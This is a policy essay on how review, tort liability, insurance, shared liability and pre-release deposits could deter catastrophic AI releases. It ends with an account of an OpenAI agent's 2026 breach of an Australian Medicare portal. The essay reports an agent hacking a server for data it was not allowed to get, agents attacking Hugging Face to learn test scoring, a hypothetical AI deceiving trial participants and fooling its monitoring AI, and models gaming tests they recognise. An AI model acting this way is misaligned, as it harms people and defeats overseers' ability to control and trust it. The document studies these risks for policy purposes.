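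The $20 million review breaks even if the chance of a $5 trillion loss is 1 in 25,000. It is worthwhile if the chance is 1 in 10,000 but not if it is 1 in 100,000, and no current evidence can show which estimate is right. People who disagree about the chance might still agree on the cheaper $3.3 million test, which is worthwhile even at 1 in 100,000 if it removes about 7% of the risk.

Counting extinction among the harms can make a review look worthwhile even when the risk is too small to estimate. At only $1 million per life, eight billion lives come to $8 quadrillion. A $20 million review that removed a tenth of the risk would then be worth buying if the chance of extinction were just 1 in 40 million. Nobody can distinguish that chance from 1 in 4 billion, at which the same review would be worth only $200,000. The same reasoning could also justify releasing AI sooner, on the grounds that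 delay might leave humanity less able to stop an asteroid. Arguments from extinction are more convincing when they rest on a specific danger that testers can look for.

Disagreement about the chance of harm also weakens liability. Gan cites Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), who show that taxes fall short when developers' beliefs about risk differ. The threat of damages has a similar weakness, because a developer responds to the harm it expects. If it puts the chance of the $5 trillion loss at one in a million, it will value the $20 million review at only $80,000. A regulator can require the review based on its own estimate, though that estimate may also be wrong.

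### Developers with other reasons to be careful

Developers may care about more than the $8 million. Baker acknowledges that AI companies have done outstanding safety work. Schneier and Sanders note that people who feared unrestrained corporate development of AI founded both OpenAI and Anthropic. But they think both companies have since given in to the market pressures their founders wanted to escape.

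Executives would also die in an extinction, which gives them a much stronger motive for caution than money does. But a 1-in-10,000 chance of death is about the risk an American faces on the roads each year. An executive who hoped to cure diseases or become extraordinarily rich might accept that risk, and eight billion other people would bear it without agreeing to it.

Even if most developers are careful, the total risk may depend mainly on one careless developer. If four developers each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 1-in-1,000 chance, the fifth accounts for 96% of the total risk. A careless developer is also the least likely to test its models voluntarily. A review requirement would add some work for the careful developers, but they probably do much of the testing already.

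### Dangers that review misses

The size of a possible harm does not make review better at finding it. If testers have no chance of detecting a danger, the $20 million spent on review is wasted whether the danger could cost $5 billion or $5 trillion. The review could even increase the risk if the developer removes other safeguards because of a clean result.

The argument for review before release is therefore strongest for abilities that testers know how to measure, such as breaking into networks or giving useful help with a biological weapon. It is weaker for a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. For that danger, money might do more good spent on better tests, or on controls that work even when the model's intentions are unknown.

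Shavell listed safety regulation among the remedies for the judgment-proof problem but saw two limits to it. A regulator can require only precautions it knows how to specify. And a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm it risks, so it may release models that society would be better off without. Giving the regulator power to refuse releases could address the second problem, if it could tell which models to refuse.

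### What delay can cost

Delaying a model's release can also cause deaths, which are irreversible. Suppose a new model would help doctors save 5,000 lives a year, so that a four-week delay would lead to about 385 deaths. Suppose the model also had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would kill 50 million people. A four-week review that cut that chance by a tenth would save 500 lives on average, more than the delay would lose. These numbers are invented, and a slightly longer delay would reverse the result.

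Deaths caused by delaying a model's release are as final for the victims as deaths in a pandemic. But a society that discovers its review is too slow can speed it up, while after extinction nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. This is a reason to give extra weight to extinction, but a much weaker reason to give extra weight to a disaster from which society would recover. Tests that cause no delay avoid this trade-off.

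Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, worries that licensed reviewers would slow the spread of AI systems that defend against attacks. He would prefer clear rules against specific kinds of misuse, perhaps with checks on who gets access to the most dangerous abilities. His objection is strong for hacking, where defenders need the same models as attackers. It is weaker for biological weapons, since nobody can vaccinate a population as quickly as a company can install an update.

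Slower development can also increase the danger. Gan describes a paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) in which faster technological development can lower total risk if staying at the current level of technology is not safe. In Gan's model, slower capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs the period in which people might misuse existing models or lose control of them.

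Gan then considers moving computing power from customers to safety research, which delays no new capability. In the main scenario, customers give up about two months' worth of services, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan assumes these starting figures and models safety research rather than review. Still, the result suggests that society can sometimes reduce the risk by diverting computing power instead of delaying new capability.

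Holding back one model achieves less if a competitor soon releases a similar one. CSIS thinks the spread of advanced hacking abilities may be inevitable. Holding a model back might then delay the danger by only a few months, which would help if companies used those months to fix their software.

Rules can also be hard to reverse. Ball told 80,000 Hours that his main concern about attempts to control AI was that society would lock itself into a bad arrangement. No one can withdraw published weights, but a legislature can repeal a bad review requirement, though companies that benefit from it may resist. A government worried about both harmful releases and bad rules could begin by requiring tests before developers publish the weights of their most capable models.

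## Proposals to make liability work for catastrophic harm

A developer worth $800 billion could never pay for most of a $5 trillion loss, so it would gain only $8 million from a review worth $50 million to society. Legal scholars and economists have suggested several ways to make the developer take the other $42 million into account. Courts could make it pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident happens. The law could also make it buy insurance, make its rivals pay what it can't, or make it put up money before a release.

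### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

A court can't collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, so Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts award punitive damages earlier, for near misses. If a model causes a limited accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the accident and also for having risked the catastrophe.

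Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The developer can pay for the accident but not for the larger loss, whose expected harm is

0.00001 × $10 trillion = $100 million

A court can charge for this risk only if the accident happens, which is one time in a hundred. The award therefore has to be a hundred times as large:

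$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

The developer would also owe $100 million in ordinary damages. Before the release, it would expect to pay 1% of $10.1 billion, or $101 million, which equals the expected harm from both dangers together. If it owed only ordinary damages for the accident, it would expect to pay $1 million.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, hides this from its human overseers and fools a second AI system meant to monitor it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant therefore receives an equal share of that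 $2 billion, or $20 million, in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

That $2 billion award is enough only if a system that dangerous was almost certain to cause a smaller accident first. If the chance of the accident was 10%, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the jury would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference.

American courts would be unlikely to make either award today. They reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and they dislike awards many times larger than the ordinary damages. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times as large. He adds in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the article, that no precedent exists for basing punitive damages on harm that never occurred, and that judges could not change these rules for AI alone. He thinks a legislature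 is more likely to act. A legislature could also announce the rule before the first accident, in time to influence developers.

### Near misses that never come, or cost too much

Under Weil's proposal, a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the jurors in the $10 billion case put the chance at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, they would award $100 billion, and it would be very hard to show which estimate was right. Weil accepts that this is difficult, but replies that regulators also need such an estimate, at least implicitly, to decide how strict to be, and must make it earlier. The jury would know how a particular system had failed and could hear experts from both sides.

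The jury would know more than the regulator, but it would need to estimate the probability more precisely. A regulator deciding whether to require the $20 million review only has to judge whether the chance of a $5 trillion loss exceeds 1 in 25,000. Under Weil's proposal, a tenfold error in the jury's estimate always produces a tenfold error in the award.

The attack on Hugging Face would have been a hard case. A jury might have decided that the agents were only trying to find out how a test would be scored, or it might have seen a break-in that OpenAI had not intended and concluded that similar agents could do far worse.

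Some catastrophes may come without a near miss. Weil concedes that his proposal works badly if developers don't expect smaller accidents first, though he sees no strong reason to think such accidents will be rare. The incidents of 2026 support him on hacking, but the first successful biological attack carried out with a model's help could itself cause a pandemic.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents and leave the large danger in place. In the clinical trial, for instance, the developer could add a filter that checks messages to participants without reducing the system's tendency to deceive people. Weil's formula, which he discusses in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is designed to keep this from lowering the punitive damages a developer expects to pay. If the developer in the $10 billion case halved the chance of an accident to 0.5%,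 the award would double to $20 billion, and the developer would still expect to pay $100 million. To pay less, it would have to make the catastrophe less likely or eliminate the smaller accidents. Weil would also allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest further precautions against the accident would have reduced the catastrophic risk too.

But if the award rises as accidents become rarer, it eventually exceeds what the developer owns. With a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident, it would be $1 trillion. An $800 billion developer could pay the full award only if the chance of a near miss was at least

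$100 million ÷ $800 billion = 1 in 8,000

For a company worth $1 billion, the chance would have to be at least 10%. A start-up could therefore be unable to pay either the punitive damages or the damages from a catastrophe. A large developer could avoid most of the charge by making small accidents extremely rare, without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. The proposal fits rich developers whose models often fail in small ways that resemble the feared catastrophe.

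It also can't cover every way a release increases danger. In another of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese laboratories learn from them, and OpenAI reacts to the competition by rushing out a model that causes harm. No court would hold Meta responsible for that harm.

### Making developers buy insurance

Weil proposes compulsory insurance to address several of these problems. A legislature would require developers to carry coverage that increases with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer could not release the model unless it convinced an insurer or raised enough capital from investors to cover the risk itself. This would restrain a developer that underestimated the danger or didn't expect any near misses. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation.

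Insurance still depends on liability, because a developer that never has to pay for harm has little to insure. The Institute for Law & AI (2025) commented that a California working group on frontier models overlooked this in its draft report.

Insurance can also make people careless, since someone else will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, studied when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard adds. Cristian Trout works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the research. He finds that insurers do best under certain conditions:

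- They have a few large customers, so it is worth inspecting each one. People in the industry told him that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate amount of attention.
- The law makes clear who must pay, preferably without proof of carelessness. Otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to hire lawyers than to prevent accidents.
- The harm appears soon after its cause. Some asbestos claims arrived decades after the exposure, when it was too late for higher premiums to change anyone's behaviour.
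- The insurer specialises in one industry and has little competition. A rival could otherwise copy its safety research or win over the customers it had made safer. A mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers, tends to do best.
- The insurer knows that it is covering the danger. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge, and the attacks then cost them $32.5 billion.

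Trout's proposal for AI follows from these findings. Only the few frontier developers would have to buy insurance, and only for specified catastrophic risks. Each policy would have a limit of at least about $2 billion and could not exclude risks such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength. It could not be a captive, an insurance company owned by the developer, because a captive would be unlikely to challenge its parent's decisions. Trout thinks a broader requirement with limits of about $100 million would do little good, because insurers would spread their attention over many customers and small accidents.

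From his conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to voluntarily sell cover for a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, and almost none to go far beyond $500 million. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government would force insurers to pool their money in a joint underwriting association, which would probably charge more. At 6% to 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, roughly what Anthropic took in each day in July 2026.

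Insurers, however, are cutting back their cover for AI-related damage. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from the policies they sell to companies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). OpenAI reportedly can't get more than about $300 million of cover, and specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million.

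Even the $2 billion policy would pay for only 0.04% of a $5 trillion loss, so its main value would have to come from the insurer's efforts at prevention. But the insurer would have little reason to prevent that particular loss. If the $20 million review removed a tenth of a 1-in-10,000 chance, it would save the insurer

0.0001 × 0.1 × $2 billion = $20,000

The developer itself would save $8 million. The insurer has a much stronger motive if smaller disasters are more likely. If it faced a 5% chance each year of having to pay the full $2 billion, removing a tenth of that risk would save it $10 million a year. Trout's proposal, like Weil's, therefore depends on finding precautions that work against both the smaller disaster and the catastrophe.

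### What nuclear insurers achieved

Nuclear power is Trout's main evidence that insurers can handle rare disasters. American electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers would not sell. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which clarified who was liable for an accident, required operators to buy insurance, limited their liability and committed the government to covering losses beyond the insurance. The insurers pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers.

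The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those that do badly. Its surcharges tend to match the federal regulator's reports and an industry safety index that is mostly kept private, so they seem to reflect real differences between plants.

The insurers also judged the overall risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected an accident that damaged a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operating one reactor. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. With a hundred reactors, that would mean an accident about every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the government's. A later study of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

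*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) credits insurers with part of a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants. Their share is hard to determine because a federal agency was licensing and inspecting the same plants. Nuclear insurers also had far longer to learn about each reactor than an AI insurer would have to learn about a model that its developer might replace within months. After inflation, the nuclear insurance pool's maximum cover is not much higher than it was in 1957, so the insurers have never taken on the largest losses.

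Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI because limiting liability leaves the public with the losses above the limit. He thinks a limit makes some sense for nuclear power, since regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but he says nobody knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable AI system. He wants AI developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst losses. Trout thinks a high limit would do little harm, because developers and insurers would take much the same precautions against any loss above a certain size. That may be true of testing, but a limit could still make a developer more willing to release a model whose main danger is a very large loss.

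CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop, similar to Price-Anderson, for AI losses that private insurers can't cover. This could persuade insurers to return to the market, but taxpayers would subsidise developers' riskiest releases unless developers paid a realistic price for the protection.

### What cyber insurers failed to do

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, expect AI insurance to develop more like insurance against hacking. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss expanding that market. Officials hoped insurers would identify the best security practices and offer discounts to companies that adopted them, as insurers had for smoke detectors.

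The market grew, but insurers mostly didn't offer the discounts. According to Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), insurers found it too hard to judge a company's security. Their long questionnaires could show that a company required a second login step, but not that it had forgotten to turn that step on for some old accounts. Most insurers then set the price by the company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent heavily on security could pay the same premium as a careless one of the same size.

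Insurers also misjudged the risk as a whole. A wave of ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. Many insurers excluded the worst events from coverage, such as attacks by foreign states or on critical infrastructure. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by the same two scholars, reports that after some attacks, the lawyers whom insurers supplied kept investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place. The lawyers feared that victims would use the information in court.

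Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still. Insurers have few past incidents to learn from and no agreed list of effective safeguards. Many companies also rely on the same few models, so one flaw could lead to thousands of claims at once. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require incident reports, tests and audits instead of waiting for insurers, though they admit that regulators would struggle with many of the same problems.

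Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on a few safeguards to demand. He also points to their profits. In 2017, insurers paid out only 32% of the premiums they collected, even though two worldwide attacks cost them about $3 billion. But an insurer can make a profit without making anyone safer. Trout acknowledges that the profits are weak evidence of how well insurers distinguish careful customers from careless ones, and come partly from the exclusions.

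His better argument is that even a crudely set premium discourages risky activity. If the premium rises with the number of people who use a model, a developer has a reason to expand more slowly, but no reason to make the model safer, such as by paying for the $20 million review.

The two sides disagree more about insurance in general than about Trout's proposal. A single insurer with a handful of customers could examine each model closely, and it wouldn't lose customers to a rival that asked fewer questions. Cyber insurance is good evidence against only increasing liability and expecting ordinary insurers to make developers more careful. It is weaker evidence against a specialised insurer that developers have to use, although nobody has yet tried one for AI.

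### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one frontier developer caused a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, the others would have to cover the remaining damages. A formula would set each developer's share according to how risky that developer was. Friedman took the idea from American state funds in which insurance companies pay the claims owed by a bankrupt member.

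Suppose there are five developers, each worth $800 billion, and one causes the $5 trillion loss. It pays $800 billion and the other four pay up to $3.2 trillion, leaving $1 trillion of the victims' losses uncompensated instead of $4.2 trillion. Weil told a reader that joint liability would raise the largest payable loss by less than a factor of ten. In this example it rises by a factor of five, and the increase would be smaller if the other developers were worth less.

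The effect on prevention could still be considerable. The $20 million review would save the responsible developer $8 million and its rivals another

0.0001 × 0.1 × $3.2 trillion = $32 million

Together the five rivals would save $40 million, so they would gain by ensuring the review took place. None would pay for it alone, because each would save only $8 million. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, share safety tools, and perhaps form a mutual, as many large American law firms have done. He suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law. The exemption would need careful limits, since rivals allowed to agree to delay a dangerous model could also use the arrangement to hold back a new competitor.

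A developer might take more risks if its rivals would pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible developer has used up everything it owns, so that it loses as much as it does under existing law. He also considers letting the rivals pay earlier if society needs the responsible company to survive, perhaps because it is close to an important safety discovery. That would again give developers a reason to take more risks, so he suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan.

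Friedman's formula may be the weakest part of the proposal. The inputs he suggests (computing power, model size and AI revenue) mostly measure how big a developer is, so a careful developer would owe more than a reckless one half its size. Similarly, a well-defended company can pay more for cyber insurance than a careless smaller one. To reward caution, someone would have to examine each developer's models and safeguards.

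Rival developers have the experts whom regulators can't afford, but they are badly placed to monitor one another because each has commercial reasons to keep its methods secret. They might learn of a danger only after the release. A catastrophe large enough to use up all the developers' money would also bankrupt the careful ones. Friedman's proposal also depends on courts, because rivals owe nothing unless a court first holds the responsible developer liable.

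### Money that a developer can lose before anything goes wrong

Punitive damages and shared residual liability make developers pay only after some harm. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the finance scholar David Tan considers a payment that a developer could lose before any harm occurs. He uses a mathematical model of a race to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that could do any intellectual work a human can. In the model, the winner takes nearly the whole prize, but an unsafe release hurts both rivals equally.

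Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, a release costs $10 billion, and there is a 10% chance that the system is unsafe and costs each rival $1 trillion. A rival can expect:

If it releases first: 0.9 × $100 billion − $10 billion − 0.1 × $1 trillion = −$20 billion

If the other releases first: −0.1 × $1 trillion = −$100 billion

Each rival would rather release first, even though it expects to lose money by doing so. The expected $100 billion loss from a disaster is included in both options, so a worse disaster would make both results worse without changing the choice. Tan concludes that fear of a shared catastrophe won't slow such a race.

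The law can change the choice by making only the company that releases the system pay. Tan suggests that the company place its own money with an independent custodian before the release, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. It would lose the money if it released the system without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong afterwards. In an ordinary catastrophe bond, outside investors put up the money and lose it if a particular disaster happens. Here the company has to put up the money itself, because otherwise it would have little to lose by skipping the certificate.

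Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice the harm each rival would suffer, or $2 trillion in the example. That would make the company count the harm to its rival as well as to itself. Tan acknowledges that no company or government could put up that much for a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit would still discourage some releases.

The required sum is so large because, in Tan's equations, the company loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which happens one time in ten. Under the rule he describes in words, the company is certain to lose the deposit if it releases without a certificate. The deposit then needs to match only the expected harm to both rivals:

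0.1 × $2 trillion = $200 billion

For the $5 trillion attack with a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening, the expected harm is $500 million, which a large developer could easily deposit. At 5% interest, leaving the money with a custodian for a year would cost the developer $25 million.

A developer in a hurry might still prefer to lose the deposit. If waiting four weeks for the certificate cost $500 million in sales, as in the earlier example of a delayed release, the developer would save nothing by waiting. Tan similarly argues that a company in the race may accept losing any deposit it can afford if winning gives it enough power. He therefore combines the deposit with an agreement to share the winner's profits.

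Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because the winner would still get the prize. The punitive damages Weil proposes might slow it, since a company that caused such a disaster would owe billions of dollars that its rival did not. But they might not deter a company that expected to win before it had to pay.

The deposit's usefulness also depends on how reliable the certificate is. If testers wrongly certify a model that behaves well because it recognises their tests, the developer can release it and keep its money.

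### How close these proposals come to review

For any of these payments to change a release decision, somebody has to judge the model's danger before the release.

| Proposal | Who judges the danger before release | Whether that person or company can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer, which has to predict a jury's later estimate | Yes, but nobody else can |
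| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Yes, if the developer has no other way to get cover |
| Shared residual liability | The developer's rivals, and whoever sets their shares | Only if the developers have agreed to allow it |
| Deposit before release | An independent certifier | No, but releasing without a certificate costs the deposit |

Of these proposals, Weil's punitive damages least resemble review before release. No outsider has to examine the model in advance, so a developer that wrongly thinks its model is safe will release it. His insurance requirement fills this gap by adding an insurer that can refuse coverage. If the law forbids release without insurance and only one insurer offers it, that insurer has much the same power over AI models as the Food and Drug Administration has over drugs. Tan's deposit amounts to an approval system in which a developer can release a model despite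 a refusal, for a fixed price.

These arrangements therefore share many of the problems of review. An insurer or certifier needs access to the model before release, may have only a few weeks with it, and can miss the same dangers as a government tester. Its work can also delay a useful product.

Officials who fear blame for a disaster may refuse too many models, whereas an insurer earns a premium only if it accepts the risk, and loses money if it accepts the wrong one. But an insurer can't lose more than the policy limit, so it may approve a model whose worst possible harm is thousands of times that limit.

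Insurance could also pay for much more testing. If five developers each paid $120 million a year and the insurer spent a quarter of that on examining their models, it would have $150 million a year for testing. That is 50% more than the American government's testing centre might one day have, and the insurer could offer testers private-sector salaries.

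## How each instrument affects what is known about the risks

Whether an expensive review is worth doing depends on the chance of a catastrophe. Nobody knows that chance, and many of the people best placed to estimate it work for the developers. The law affects how hard they look for dangers and whether they tell anyone what they find.

### Using what developers already know

Shavell favoured liability where those who create a risk know more about it than regulators do, and Weil thinks this describes AI. An official has to learn which precautions work before writing a safety rule. A developer that expects to pay damages can choose among redesigning the model, testing it for longer and trying it out on its own staff before selling it. It also has a reason to look for dangers that no rule covers, whereas a company that only has to follow rules can stop once it has met them.

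Weil also argues that liability can work while people still disagree about the risk. Suppose half of a legislature thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and the other half thinks the chance is 0.01%. A $200,000 safeguard would halve the risk. The first group values it at $500,000 and the second at $5,000, so they can't agree on a rule that requires it. A regulator deciding whether to approve the model would face the same dispute. But both groups could vote for a law that makes the developer pay for whatever harm occurs, even though the first group would expect it to cost the developer $1 million and the second $10,000.

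In Weil's account, the injuries people actually suffer determine what developers pay. For fairly common accidents, these injuries also help show how large the risk is. If developers release thirty models a year, a 1% chance of an accident per model means one about every three years, and a 0.01% chance means one about every 333 years. A decade or two of lawsuits would therefore give a good idea of which estimate was right. But lawsuits can't settle whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per model, because the first catastrophe would take centuries to happen on either estimate.

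Lawsuits are more useful for learning about harm to strangers than about harm to users. Weil points out that unhappy users can complain or move to a competitor, which gives the developer some feedback. A non-user whose identity an AI agent has stolen can't switch to a competitor, and the developer may hear of the theft only when the victim sues.

### What lawsuits bring to light

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over emails and test results that it would never have published. Ramakrishnan cites research on cars which found that injured people's lawyers helped uncover defects and start recalls. He expects negligence suits to reveal more than strict liability suits, because the victim has to find out what the company did wrong.

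The families suing OpenAI are looking into how it tested GPT-4o before release. The Raines' complaint alleges that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward the model's launch to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day. It also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to test the model by attacking it. Another suit claims that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

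The Raines made their allegations when they filed the suit, before the exchange of evidence, so the court proceedings did not produce them. A settlement can also end a case before a trial makes the evidence public, as one did in Garcia's.

Ramakrishnan's proposal to let courts infer fault from an evident malfunction would weaken this benefit, since a plaintiff could win without showing what the developer did wrong. He accepts this because he thinks it unfair to make a victim with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. He also expects many plaintiffs to investigate anyway, because evidence of outrageous conduct leads to larger awards.

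### Why a developer might prefer not to know

A company has a reason not to write documents that a court can force it to disclose. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of damages discourages developers from investigating the harm their models do and from disclosing what they find. A study of a model's dangers can help victims prove that the model injured them. Victims can also use it to prove that the developer knew of the danger, which may expose the developer to punitive damages.

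Lawyers have seen this problem with toxic chemicals. In 1997 the legal scholar Margaret Berger, whom Ramakrishnan cites, explained why a company might rationally decide that testing and disclosure were against its interests. Regulators can demand tests and reports from makers of chemicals and cars, but Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI. He also sees no reason to assume that AI developers are much more selfless than other makers of dangerous products, though he doesn't claim that they care only about money.

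Suppose a released model has already caused $100 million of harm, though the victims would struggle to prove it. A $1 million study would establish the link and allow the developer to prevent another $40 million of harm. The study is clearly good for society. Whether it is good for the developer depends on what happens in court:

| | Chance that victims prove the model caused the harm | Chance that they prove carelessness | Developer's expected cost |
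|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no study | 20% | Not needed | $28 million |
| Strict liability, study | 80% | Not needed | $81 million |
| Negligence, no study | 20% | 50% | $14 million |
| Negligence, study that impresses the jury | 80% | 25% | $21 million |
| Negligence, study that the jury holds against the developer | 80% | 90% | $73 million |

The developer does better without the study in every case. Under strict liability, the victims lack only proof that the model caused the harm. The study gives them that proof, which is very expensive for the developer, whose diligence is no defence. Under negligence, a jury may give the developer credit for investigating, or may conclude that it knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

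Ramakrishnan therefore doubts that replacing negligence with strict liability would solve the problem. Victims would no longer need to prove carelessness to win, but evidence of it could still bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, but ordinary damages alone often give companies too little reason to be careful.

Developers have a better incentive to look for flaws before release. If a test finds a flaw before anyone is hurt, and the developer can fix it, the test may prevent injuries. The problem is flaws that a developer can find but not remove. Testers have jailbroken every leading model they have tried, so any developer that tests thoroughly will release its model with a written record of known weaknesses.

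A developer sued for negligence can also benefit from not having tested its model. The victim has to show that the skipped test would have prevented the injury, and nobody knows what it would have found. Weil treats this as a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. A developer would gain much less from not testing if judges applied this rule to AI models.

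### Extra damages for not looking

Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that could make it more expensive for developers to remain ignorant of risks. A developer that loses a lawsuit to a victim would owe additional damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired competent, independent outsiders to look for that kind of harm. After a catastrophe, directors and senior executives could be personally liable if their company had not hired such outsiders. A developer could also face penalties for leaving out a precaution that a comparable rival used and that might have prevented the catastrophe.

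All these penalties depend on somebody suing and winning. In the strict liability example, the extra damages needed to make the study worthwhile are

($81 million − $28 million) ÷ 0.20 = $265 million

If victims had only a 2% chance of winning without the study, the figure would be about $3.9 billion. The penalty has to be largest when staying silent is most likely to hide the harm. After the worst catastrophes, it would fall on a company that already couldn't pay. Taking executives' personal fortunes would add little to what the victims received, though the threat of losing them might still make executives more careful.

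Ramakrishnan thinks the proposals are worth considering but doubts that any change to liability can cancel the discouragement liability creates. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to empower independent companies or officials to check that this work is done properly before anyone is harmed.

He used to be more optimistic about liability. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the United States should regulate AI by building on tort law. He wrote that detailed safety rules might be premature because people understood AI safety poorly and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now says that AI safety is still poorly understood but dangerous capabilities are emerging. Liability would have discouraged investigation in 2024 as well, but there was less for developers to find. Weil also thinks the risks are poorly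 understood, but he concludes that this favors liability, because he thinks a regulator needs agreement about the risks more than a court does.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it turned to a website of statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It found a way to make the server carry out the agent's instructions without a password and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament, to reconstruct what followed.

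| Period in 2026 | Days | Who is known to have been aware of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 | OpenAI and, gradually, the Australian government |

OpenAI found the breach while searching billions of training and evaluation runs after the July attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so the company may have known slightly longer than the table shows. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The public learned of the breach on 24 September.

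In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. By the end of the month, the company said the agent had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. It still had no evidence of access to medical records. The first report was therefore incomplete, even after four weeks of waiting.

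The case strongly supports the view that developers know things about their models that nobody else does. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Australia had no realistic chance of suing OpenAI until the company reported itself.

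### Reasons for the delay

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the organisations affected. He also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He conceded neither was a good enough reason.

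Fear of legal trouble would also explain the delay. The Australian government is considering whether the hack broke the law, and OpenAI could have foreseen that in August. But embarrassment would explain the delay as well, and so would a large backlog, since the company has now told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. The released papers concern the government's handling of the breach, so they are unlikely to show OpenAI's motives. The company's internal messages from August and early September would be better evidence. A lawsuit might force OpenAI to produce them, though it could probably withhold its lawyers' advice.

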